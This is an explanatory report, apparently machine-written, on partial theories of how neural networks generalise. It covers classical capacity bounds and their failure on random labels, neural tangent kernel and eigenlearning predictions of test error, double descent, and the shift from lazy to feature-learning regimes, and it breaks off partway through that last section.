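# Predicting how neural networks generalise: partial theories, the limits that connect them, and what they say about AI safety

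## What a theory of generalisation has to predict

In machine learning, generalisation is the behaviour of a trained model on inputs that were not in its training data. No single theory predicts it for neural networks, the models behind current language and image systems. Several partial theories each predict some aspect of training or generalisation under simplifying assumptions, such as infinitely many neurons or very small starting weights. To judge these theories, readers need some vocabulary and some idea of why an older kind of theory had problems.

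### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, $\theta$. The layout of layers and connections is the architecture. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and the functions an architecture can produce make up its model class.

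Training starts from random weights. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest increase, so the update moves the other way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

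Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. True error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Researchers can't compute true error directly, so they estimate it with test error, the share of examples kept out of training that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and true error. A network that has only memorised its training set has no training error and a large gap.

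These definitions assume that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) spells out. If a classifier learns from daytime photographs, other daytime photographs from the same collection satisfy the assumption. Photographs taken at night are out-of-distribution, and ordinary test error does not measure how well the classifier performs on them.

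### Bounding every function at once

Classical learning theory tries to guarantee generalisation by fixing a model class before seeing any data, then showing that training error and true error are close for every function in the class simultaneously. This property is called uniform convergence. Where it holds, training error is a fair guide to true error whichever function training produces, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the details of training.

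The simplest case is a class $\mathcal{H}$ with finitely many functions. For one function fixed in advance, the training error is an average over $n$ independent trials, so it is exponentially unlikely to land far from the true error. The chance that at least one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions lands that far off is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large. Solving for the distance gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

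$$\text{true error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee, which is why textbooks advise keeping models simple.

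A modest image classifier with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can express at most $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ functions. With 50,000 training images, the square root in the formula comes to about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 is "vacuous", meaning that it guarantees nothing. Bringing the square root down even to 1 would take about 18 million images.

One reply was that the calculation counts every function the architecture can express, whereas SGD might reach only a small, simple subset of them. If this "effective capacity" were low, the classical explanation would still hold.

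### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck. They kept everything else the same, including the architectures and learning rates. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training didn't stall, even though random labels leave no pattern to learn. The results below are for versions of the Inception architecture trained without explicit regularisation, the usual methods for discouraging overfitting.

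| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. Regularisation helped but was not needed for good generalisation. On CIFAR10 with true labels, random cropping and a penalty on large weights together raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

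A capacity bound depends on the model class and the number of examples but not on the labels, so it must be the same for both CIFAR10 runs. In the random-label run, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. For the true-label run, that bound allows a test error of up to 90%, far above the measured 14%. Using effective capacity, which counts only the functions SGD can reach, doesn't help, because SGD with the same settings also reached functions that fit the random labels.

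Other classical measures fail similarly. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random plus-or-minus labels, and for these networks it is near its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the output of training changes when one example changes. It is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

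As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical results remain true, but their conditions do not hold here. One way to apply them remained, because the relevant class might be only the set of functions that SGD reaches on the true labels.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Much of the work after 2016 took that route, usually by replacing the count of weights with some measure of their size after training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two leading bounds of this type change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with one example per SGD step, until the networks fitted 99% of the data by a set margin. With $m$ training examples, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Ten times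 as much data therefore cut the error by nearly two thirds but multiplied the bounds by almost five. The bounds rose because they depend on how far the weights move from their starting point, and that distance grew with the amount of data. The trend was milder with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which every bound of this family must fail, not just these particular ones, however one prunes the class. The case uses a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and a vast number of coordinates containing only Gaussian noise. After training, the classifier's signal weights point the right way, while its noise weights are a sum of the training examples' noise, with each example's noise multiplied by its label.

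1. On a fresh input, the new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and their product is close to zero. The signal decides, and test error is tiny.
2. Take the training set $S$ and reverse the sign of the noise in every example, leaving the signal and label alone. Call the result $S'$. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a dataset as $S$.
3. On each example in $S'$, the signal contributes $+4$ towards the right answer and the stored noise about $-32$. The classifier gets every example wrong.
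4. Uniform convergence requires a function's error on every typical dataset to be near its true error. For this classifier and $S'$, one error is 1 and the other nearly 0.
5. The definition does allow one to discard a small fraction of datasets as atypical, but it must be the same fraction for all functions. Since $S'$ is as typical as $S$, such bad pairs remain whichever fraction one discards.

The bound is therefore close to 1 even for a class that contains only functions training produces, all with almost no test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Yet when they moved each training point onto the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified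 the entire set. Its decision boundary was accurate on the large scale but bent around individual training points, and these bends make the uniform convergence bound large.

The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. Nearly all existing techniques give bounds of this kind. The proof leaves open whether uniform convergence might work for training with explicit regularisation.

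*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that generalisation never needed rethinking, because older tools can already account for networks that fit random labels. In the formula above, one can replace $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P$ is any weighting of functions chosen before seeing the data. If $P$ gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses to a small file gets a good bound, even when its class also contains functions that fit noise. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) uses compression-based bounds to obtain non-vacuous guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

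Wilson is right that random labels do not invalidate every bound, but a bound computed from the trained network does not explain why training found a compressible function. The tightest compression bounds are also odd explanations. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analysed one and found that its complexity term barely changed as the training set grew. Most of the bound came from the errors of the compressed network, which were large even on the training data. Many other measures were fragile. For example, switching optimiser moved the path norm, a popular measure of weight size, from around $10^5$ to around $10^{-1}$ while test error hardly changed.

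### From guarantees to predictions

With most of the theories in the rest of this report, researchers try to calculate what will typically happen for a given architecture and data distribution, rather than what is guaranteed to happen. They then compare the calculated value with an experiment. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see this approach as what unites a young field that they propose calling "learning mechanics".

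An average-case theory is easier to refute than a bound. An upper bound of 60% on test error is consistent with a measured error of 5% or 50%, but a measurement of 20% would count against a theory that predicts 12%. Unlike a classical bound, which holds for any data distribution, an average-case theory requires some knowledge of the data. It also gives no guarantee about the error from an unlucky training set.

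Calculating the typical behaviour of billions of interacting weights is hopeless without simplification, and theorists usually simplify by taking a limit. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, is the standard comparison. It relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and physicists derive it by letting the number of molecules go to infinity. The law is accurate for an ordinary parcel of air because even a finite number of molecules can be large enough for their individual irregularities to average out.

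Taking a limit of a neural network means letting some quantity go to infinity or to zero and working out the simpler behaviour that the network approaches. The quantity may be the width (the number of neurons in a hidden layer), the number of training examples, or the scale of the starting weights. The result also depends on what else one adjusts along the way. For example, infinitely wide networks behave in two quite different ways depending on how fast their weights shrink as width grows. A limit is useful only if real networks are near it, which has to be measured.

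### Two idealisations of training

Gradient descent itself has a limit. As the learning rate goes to zero, the separate steps merge into a smooth path, gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

The path depends on where the weights start, and one can ask what the network has learned at any moment along it.

The other idealisation drops the path altogether. One starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and conditions it on the training set. The result is the Bayesian posterior. When the loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answers over $n$ examples, it has the form

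$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,e^{-nL(\theta)}$$

A crude picture of the posterior is the collection of weights left after drawing random weights many times and discarding every draw that doesn't fit the training data. Functions that many weight settings produce will appear more often in this collection than functions that need a precise arrangement of weights. This picture doesn't include training time, so theories built on it describe what changes as examples are added.

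Real training follows gradients, so a posterior-based theory must explain why its conclusions carry over. There is evidence that they partly do. The analysis in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) draws on the finding that a function's posterior probability correlates strongly with how often SGD ends up at that function. Zhang and Louis also found that a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as data grew. The bound makes no reference to the optimiser, so it cannot capture any effect the optimiser has. Researchers still disagree about how much this leaves out. In the discussion under the 2026 essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one commenter expected posterior probabilities to govern much of what SGD does, while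 another called SGD "a meaningfully different thing".

### Four targets

"Predicting generalisation" can mean at least four things, and a theory that manages one may have nothing to offer on the others.

1. Test error. Given an architecture, a data distribution and a number of examples, how often will the network be wrong on new inputs from the same distribution? The same question in reverse asks for the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

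2. The order in which things are learned. A network might separate animals from vehicles long before it separates cats from dogs. A theory should say which comes first, and ideally when.

3. Which of several fitting solutions training selects. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, a situation known as underspecification, and the tendency to favour some of these solutions is the method's inductive bias. Linear regression with more features than examples has a clean answer. Starting from zero, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Knowing the selection rule still doesn't settle how good the selection is. When Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST this way, preprocessing the images raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

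4. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass both have zero training error, and both have zero test error if the test photographs come from the same source. They part ways at the first cow on a beach. A perfect theory of test error would not distinguish them, so a prediction here has to go through the choice between solutions, and then work out what the chosen one does where there was no data.

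## Predicting test error when features stay fixed

In the best understood limit of a neural network, every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. With a common scaling of the starting weights, the network's features barely change during training, so training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Researchers call this the lazy, NTK or fixed-kernel regime. A short formula gives the expected test error in this regime, and it has been accurate in small experiments.

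### Random wide networks

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and inputs with $d$ coordinates:

$$f(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ start as independent standard Gaussians. For a fixed input, the output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when $m$ is large. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, its covariance describes it completely. The covariance measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together across random draws of the weights.

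Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, later gave a new proof for fully connected networks whose depth, input size and output size stay fixed as the hidden layers widen. Leaving out bias terms, one can compute the covariance layer by layer:

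$$G_1(x,x') = \frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad G_{\ell+1}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(u')\big]$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian with covariance $G_\ell$.

This already gives a theory of Bayesian learning, with the Gaussian process as the prior. Conditioning the prior on the training data gives a posterior in closed form. The posterior's mean prediction is also what you get by training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network with gradient descent and averaging the results over random starting weights. Training all the layers leads to a different kernel.

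### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient flow minimises the squared loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, including one outside the training set, changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i} K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when a change of weights that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. Each training example therefore changes the output at $x$ in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to $x$, as measured by $K$. The equation is exact at any width, but it is hard to use because $K$ depends on the gradients, which change with the weights during training.

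Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this difficulty disappears at infinite width. The kernel is then the same for every random draw of the starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. In the one-layer network above, $K$ is an average over $m$ neurons, which settles to a fixed value as $m$ grows. Each $a_j$ affects the output only through a factor of $1/\sqrt m$. If every $a_j$ moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, the $m$ contributions add up to a change of order 1 in the output, while each neuron has hardly changed. The limiting kernel also has a layer-by-layer formula:

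$$K_1 = G_1, \qquad K_{\ell+1} = K_\ell\,\dot G_{\ell+1} + G_{\ell+1}$$

where $\dot G$ is computed like $G$ but with the derivative of $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$. The last term comes from training the final layer and the other from training the layers before it.

Because the weights barely move, one can replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

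$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This linearised network is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights. Its features are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which are fixed before training begins. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the real and linearised outputs stay within order $1/\sqrt m$ of each other throughout training. The proof requires a learning rate below a threshold and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalues on the training data.

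Trained to zero loss, and with its starting output subtracted, the linearised network predicts

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y$$

where $X$ is the list of training inputs and $y$ the list of their labels. This is kernel regression. Of all the weight settings that fit the data exactly, it picks the one closest to $\theta_0$, which is the selection rule for linear regression from the previous section.

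Lee and colleagues also compared the two idealisations of training, gradient descent and Bayesian inference, by training an ensemble of 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the gradient-descent theory throughout training, and by the end differed noticeably from those of the Bayesian posterior. At infinite width both methods produce Gaussian distributions over functions, but in general gradient descent on all layers does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

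### From eigenvalues to test error

The regression formula gives the prediction for one particular training set. To find the average error over training sets, one splits the problem into the kernel's eigenmodes. These are functions $\phi_i$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

with the average taken over the data distribution. For inputs spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, the eigenmodes are sines and cosines. Slowly varying waves tend to have the larger eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Any target that the kernel can express is a sum $\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, where $v_i$ is the target's weight on mode $i$.

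*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) and *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derive equivalent formulas for the expected test error. Peter Sollich found an early version in 2001. The calculation has three steps.

1. Given $n$ training examples, solve for the one positive number $\kappa$ that satisfies
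$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n$$
2. Compute the learnability of each mode, $\mathcal{L}_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$. This is the fraction of $v_i$ that the regression recovers on average.
3. With noise-free labels, the expected squared error on new inputs is
$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\;\sum_i (1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2\,v_i^2$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as a soft threshold. The regression learns modes with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ and almost nothing of those well below it. More data lowers the threshold. The factor in front of the sum accounts for how predictions vary between training sets.

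Suppose, for example, that a kernel has one mode with $\lambda=1$ and a hundred modes with $\lambda=0.01$, and there are 10 training examples. Then $\kappa=0.1$, since $1/1.1 + 100\times 0.01/0.11 = 0.91+9.09 = 10$. The large mode has learnability 0.91 and each small mode 0.09. The sum of squared learnabilities is 1.65, so the factor in front is $10/8.35 = 1.2$. The error is $1.2\times 0.09^2$, or about 0.01, if the target is the large mode alone, and $1.2\times 0.91^2$, or about 0.99, if it is one of the small modes. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on either target, so ten examples are enough to learn the large mode but barely help with a small one, even though the network and inputs are the same.

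In step 1, the learnabilities add up to the number of examples. Simon and colleagues proved that this holds exactly for kernel regression without regularisation, for any kernel. An architecture that raises the learnability of some modes must therefore lower that of others. A kernel predicts well when the target has most of its weight on modes with large eigenvalues, which Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment.

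Two extensions matter below. Random label noise of variance $\epsilon^2$ adds $\epsilon^2$ to the sum in step 3. A ridge penalty $\delta$, which discourages large changes in the weights during training, adds $\delta/\kappa$ to the left-hand side in step 1. The penalty raises $\kappa$ and so lowers every learnability.

Unlike the sum rule, the error formula relies on an approximation: its derivation replaces the eigenmodes with independent Gaussian variables with the same variances. The actual eigenmodes are all functions of the same input, so they are not independent, and one can construct cases in which the approximation fails. Experiments are needed to test whether it is accurate enough for a given dataset.

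### How close the predictions come

Two approximations need checking, because the theory replaces a real network with kernel regression and then replaces the regression's actual error with the formula.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using kernel regression with the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The measured errors followed the predicted curves for both. The two tasks had almost the same eigenvalues, but the 0-versus-1 labels had more of their weight on the top modes, which explains why that task needs fewer examples. The formula was also accurate for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

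Simon and colleagues tested both approximations at once by training real networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each. Their targets included eigenmodes on a circle, a sphere and the corners of a hypercube, as well as two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula closely matched the measured error in every case. On the hypercube, its predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. The match was poorer at higher learning rates. *Is deeper better?* (2020) likewise found that wide networks approach the test error of their tangent kernel only when the learning rate is small enough.

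For larger models, Lee and colleagues compared a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, with its linearisation. When both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, their outputs and accuracy curves agreed well. The gap between networks and their linearisations shrank with width and grew with dataset size. Similarly, Canatar and colleagues found that a network with 50,000 hidden neurons followed the theory only up to a certain number of examples.

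To use the formula, one has to know the target's weight on every mode, including the parts that nobody has measured. Simon and colleagues estimated these weights and the eigenvalues from roughly 10,000 labelled images. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, showed that one can often do without them. With a ridge penalty, training error is a fixed fraction of test error, and the fraction doesn't depend on the target. One can estimate it from the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$ of the kernel matrix on the training data:

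$$\text{test error} \;\approx\; \text{training error}\;\Big/\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\delta}{\delta+\hat\lambda_i}\Big)^{2}$$

Statisticians have known this estimate as generalised cross-validation since the 1970s. Wei and colleagues applied it to tangent kernels of residual networks on datasets including CIFAR-100 and found it accurate across a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties. Bounds based on the size of the weights grew while the real error fell, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for trained networks.

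These kernels came from finite networks, many of them pretrained on ImageNet, so their features were not random. On four image datasets, regression with such a kernel had an error 1.4 to 6 percentage points higher than fine-tuning the whole network. (Fine-tuning is often close to linear, which matters for a later section.) Pretraining helped because it improved the alignment between the kernel and the labels. We can use the theory to measure that improvement once we have the pretrained network, but not to explain how pretraining produced it.

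A more recent extension predicts the eigenmodes themselves. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, had listed as a limitation that researchers knew the eigenmodes of the tangent kernel in only the simplest cases. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a good approximation for the kernels of fully connected networks, using only the variances $\gamma_i$ of the data along its principal directions. The eigenmodes are roughly polynomials in those directions. A polynomial of degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has the eigenvalue

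$$\lambda_\alpha \approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and the constants $c$ depend on the kernel. Functions of low degree in high-variance directions are therefore the easiest to learn. Karkada and colleagues proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and used it to predict test errors on CIFAR-5m (a large synthetic relative of CIFAR-10), the house-number dataset SVHN and ImageNet without computing a kernel matrix. They still needed labels to estimate the target's polynomial components.

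*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that alignment with the tangent kernel at the start of training could rank tasks by how hard they are for real networks to learn. This supports a weaker use of the theory, since the ranking may be right even where the predicted error is wrong.

### Double descent

In many models, test error falls, climbs to a sharp peak and falls again as the training data grows, whereas classical statistics would predict only a fall. This pattern is called double descent, and it also appears when the data stays fixed and the model grows. The peak comes near the point where the model is just flexible enough to fit every training label.

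The formula reproduces this. The table continues the example above, with a target on one of the small modes and label noise of variance 0.1. The last column includes the noise in the test labels.

| Examples | Factor $n/(n-\sum\mathcal{L}_i^2)$ | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

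When $n$ is just below 101, the number of modes, nearly every mode has learnability close to 1, so the sum of squared learnabilities is almost $n$ and the factor becomes very large. Without noise this has little effect, because the remaining error that it multiplies is tiny. With noise, the regression can only just fit every noisy label, and it needs large, erratic weights to do so. Once there are more examples than modes, it can no longer fit all the noise and averages it out instead.

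A ridge penalty flattens the peak. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 at $n=100$ reduces the factor from 101 to 2.2 and the total error from 10.1 to about 0.4, although the error without noise rises from 0.01 to 0.16. For a kernel with equal eigenvalues, Canatar and colleagues showed that the best penalty removes the peak. They also showed that parts of the target in modes the kernel has not yet learned act like noise. On high-dimensional spheres, where the kernel has large groups of equal eigenvalues, the error can therefore have a peak for each group.

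The same mechanism accounts for a 2020 finding by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues that, early in training, the test error of ordinary image classifiers hardly depends on the size of the training set. Simon and colleagues explain this by treating early stopping as a ridge penalty. After training for a time $\tau$, the threshold $\kappa$ cannot be below about $1/\tau$, so extra examples make no difference until training has run long enough for the amount of data, rather than the training time, to limit how low $\kappa$ can go. Their kernel regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern they measured in a residual network on CIFAR-10.

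### Targets that fixed features learn slowly

Because the kernel is fixed before training, a network in this regime cannot learn from the labels which parts of the input matter. For example, suppose each input is a list of 100 random signs, $\pm1$, and the label is the product of three of them. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all coordinates alike, so the 161,700 possible products of three coordinates are all eigenmodes with the same eigenvalue. If the right triple has a learnability of one half, so does every other triple. By the sum rule, learnabilities add up to at most $n$, the number of training examples, so reaching one half takes more than 80,000 examples.

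The number of examples this kind of kernel needs grows roughly as $d^3$ for products of three of the $d$ coordinates, and can grow exponentially for products of more. For parity, the product of all $d$ coordinates, Simon and colleagues proved that the number needed is proportional to $2^{d-1}$. Gradient-trained networks also learn parity poorly, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to kernels. A fairer comparison needs a target that is hard to learn with fixed features but easy for networks to learn.

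Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, supplied one by comparing two targets that depend on three unknown coordinates:

$$h_1 = z_1z_2z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$$

Abbe and colleagues proved that any linear method (regression on features fixed in advance) needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either $h_1$ or $h_2$. A two-layer network that can change its features, trained with SGD, learns $h_2$ from order $d$ examples, but it cannot learn $h_1$ from that few. This is because $h_2$ has a staircase structure, in which each term adds just one new coordinate to those already present. They also showed that a version of this property is necessary for learning with order $d$ examples in their setting, and sufficient except for a negligible set of special cases. If the staircase slowly gets longer as $d$ grows, the number of examples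 the network needs remains polynomial in $d$, while the number every linear method needs grows faster than any polynomial.

A similar gap appears for an even simpler target, a label computed by a single neuron with unknown weights. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites results showing that one trained neuron learns this target from about $d\log d$ examples, but the error of the corresponding kernel method does not approach zero for any number of examples polynomial in $d$.

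If fixed features are so inefficient, their good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 need explaining. Ghorbani and colleagues traced these results to the inputs. In their model, the label depends on only $d_0$ of the $d$ input directions, and the variance of the inputs along those directions is $r^2$ times larger than along the rest. They proved that kernel regression then needs roughly $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$, where

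$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\big(d_0,\; d/r^2\big)$$

When inputs have 1,024 directions of equal variance and only 16 are relevant, a kernel needs on the order of $10^{12}$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree 4. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, it needs about 65,000. In photographs, the coarse, low-frequency pattern of light and dark contains most of the variance and most of the information about the label, so a kernel that favours high-variance directions already favours the informative ones.

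To test this explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of images in Fashion-MNIST, a clothing dataset, which made the variance more even across directions. On the original images, a two-layer network and its kernel had similar accuracy, but the kernel's accuracy fell much faster as the noise increased. They got the same result when they replaced the coarse part of the images with noise, both on Fashion-MNIST and with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

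A gap also appears on unaltered images when there is enough data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They compared it with the tangent kernel of the same network at its starting weights and with the infinite-width kernel, using the same optimiser settings for all three. Test error fell approximately as $n^{-\beta}$.

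| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Error after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 49% of its previous value |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 61% |
| Kernel of the finite network at its start | 0.185 | 65% |

Because the exponents differ, the kernel's relative disadvantage grows with the dataset. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 1,024, changed the learning rate within a practical range, or removed early stopping. When they fixed the training set at 4,000 examples and kept widening the network, its test error on these tasks first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

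This is compatible with the close matches in smaller experiments. Networks and kernels agree when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and most practical networks don't meet that condition. Vyas and colleagues also observed the features changing by recomputing the tangent kernel at intervals during training and running a new regression with each version. The kernels continued to improve through most of training, contrary to earlier reports that the kernel settles after a few epochs. They also trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images and used each final kernel to fit 500 examples. The kernels from networks trained on more images gave lower test error.

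## Limits in which networks learn features

The features of an infinitely wide network can change during training. They stayed fixed in the previous section because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum over neurons. With a smaller factor, training has to move each neuron much further, and this changes the features.

### Dividing by the square root of the width, or by the width

A network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons outputs the sum of $N$ contributions, $a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, divided by either $\sqrt N$ or $N$. Each contribution starts with a size of about 1 and a random sign. If training has to raise the output at some input by 1, and each neuron supplies an equal share of the increase, the amounts for $N=10{,}000$ are roughly as follows.

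| | Divide by $\sqrt N = 100$ | Divide by $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change needed in the sum | 100 | 10,000 |
| Change needed per neuron | 0.01 | 1 |
| Learning rate needed | about 1 | about 10,000 |

With division by $\sqrt N$, each contribution changes by 1% of its starting size, and by a smaller percentage in wider networks. This is the fixed-kernel or "lazy" regime. With division by $N$, each contribution changes by as much as its starting size at any width. The incoming weights $w_j$, which determine what inputs activate a neuron, also move substantially, so the network's features change. This is the feature-learning, "rich" or mean-field regime.

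The last row matters because a smaller factor also shrinks the gradients. When we divide by $N$, each gradient is 100 times smaller and each weight has to move 100 times further, so the learning rate must be 10,000 times larger. Without that increase, the network would hardly train.

### Switching regimes without changing the network

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is not even necessary for lazy training. Multiply the output of almost any differentiable model by a large constant $\alpha$, after subtracting its starting value so that it begins at zero. A tiny change in the weights is now enough to fit the labels, and training ends before the gradients have changed much. For squared loss, they measure this with

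$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2}$$

where $f_0$ is the starting output, $y$ the labels, and $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If $\kappa$ is much less than 1, the loss falls a long way before the first derivatives change, and the network behaves like its linearisation. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$.

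For a two-layer network with $N$ neurons and a factor $s$ in front of the sum, $\kappa$ is at most about $1/\sqrt N + 1/(Ns)$, up to constants. With 10,000 neurons, this bound is 0.02 for $s=1/\sqrt N$, which guarantees lazy training. For $s=1/N$ it is about 1, which allows feature learning but doesn't prove that it happens.

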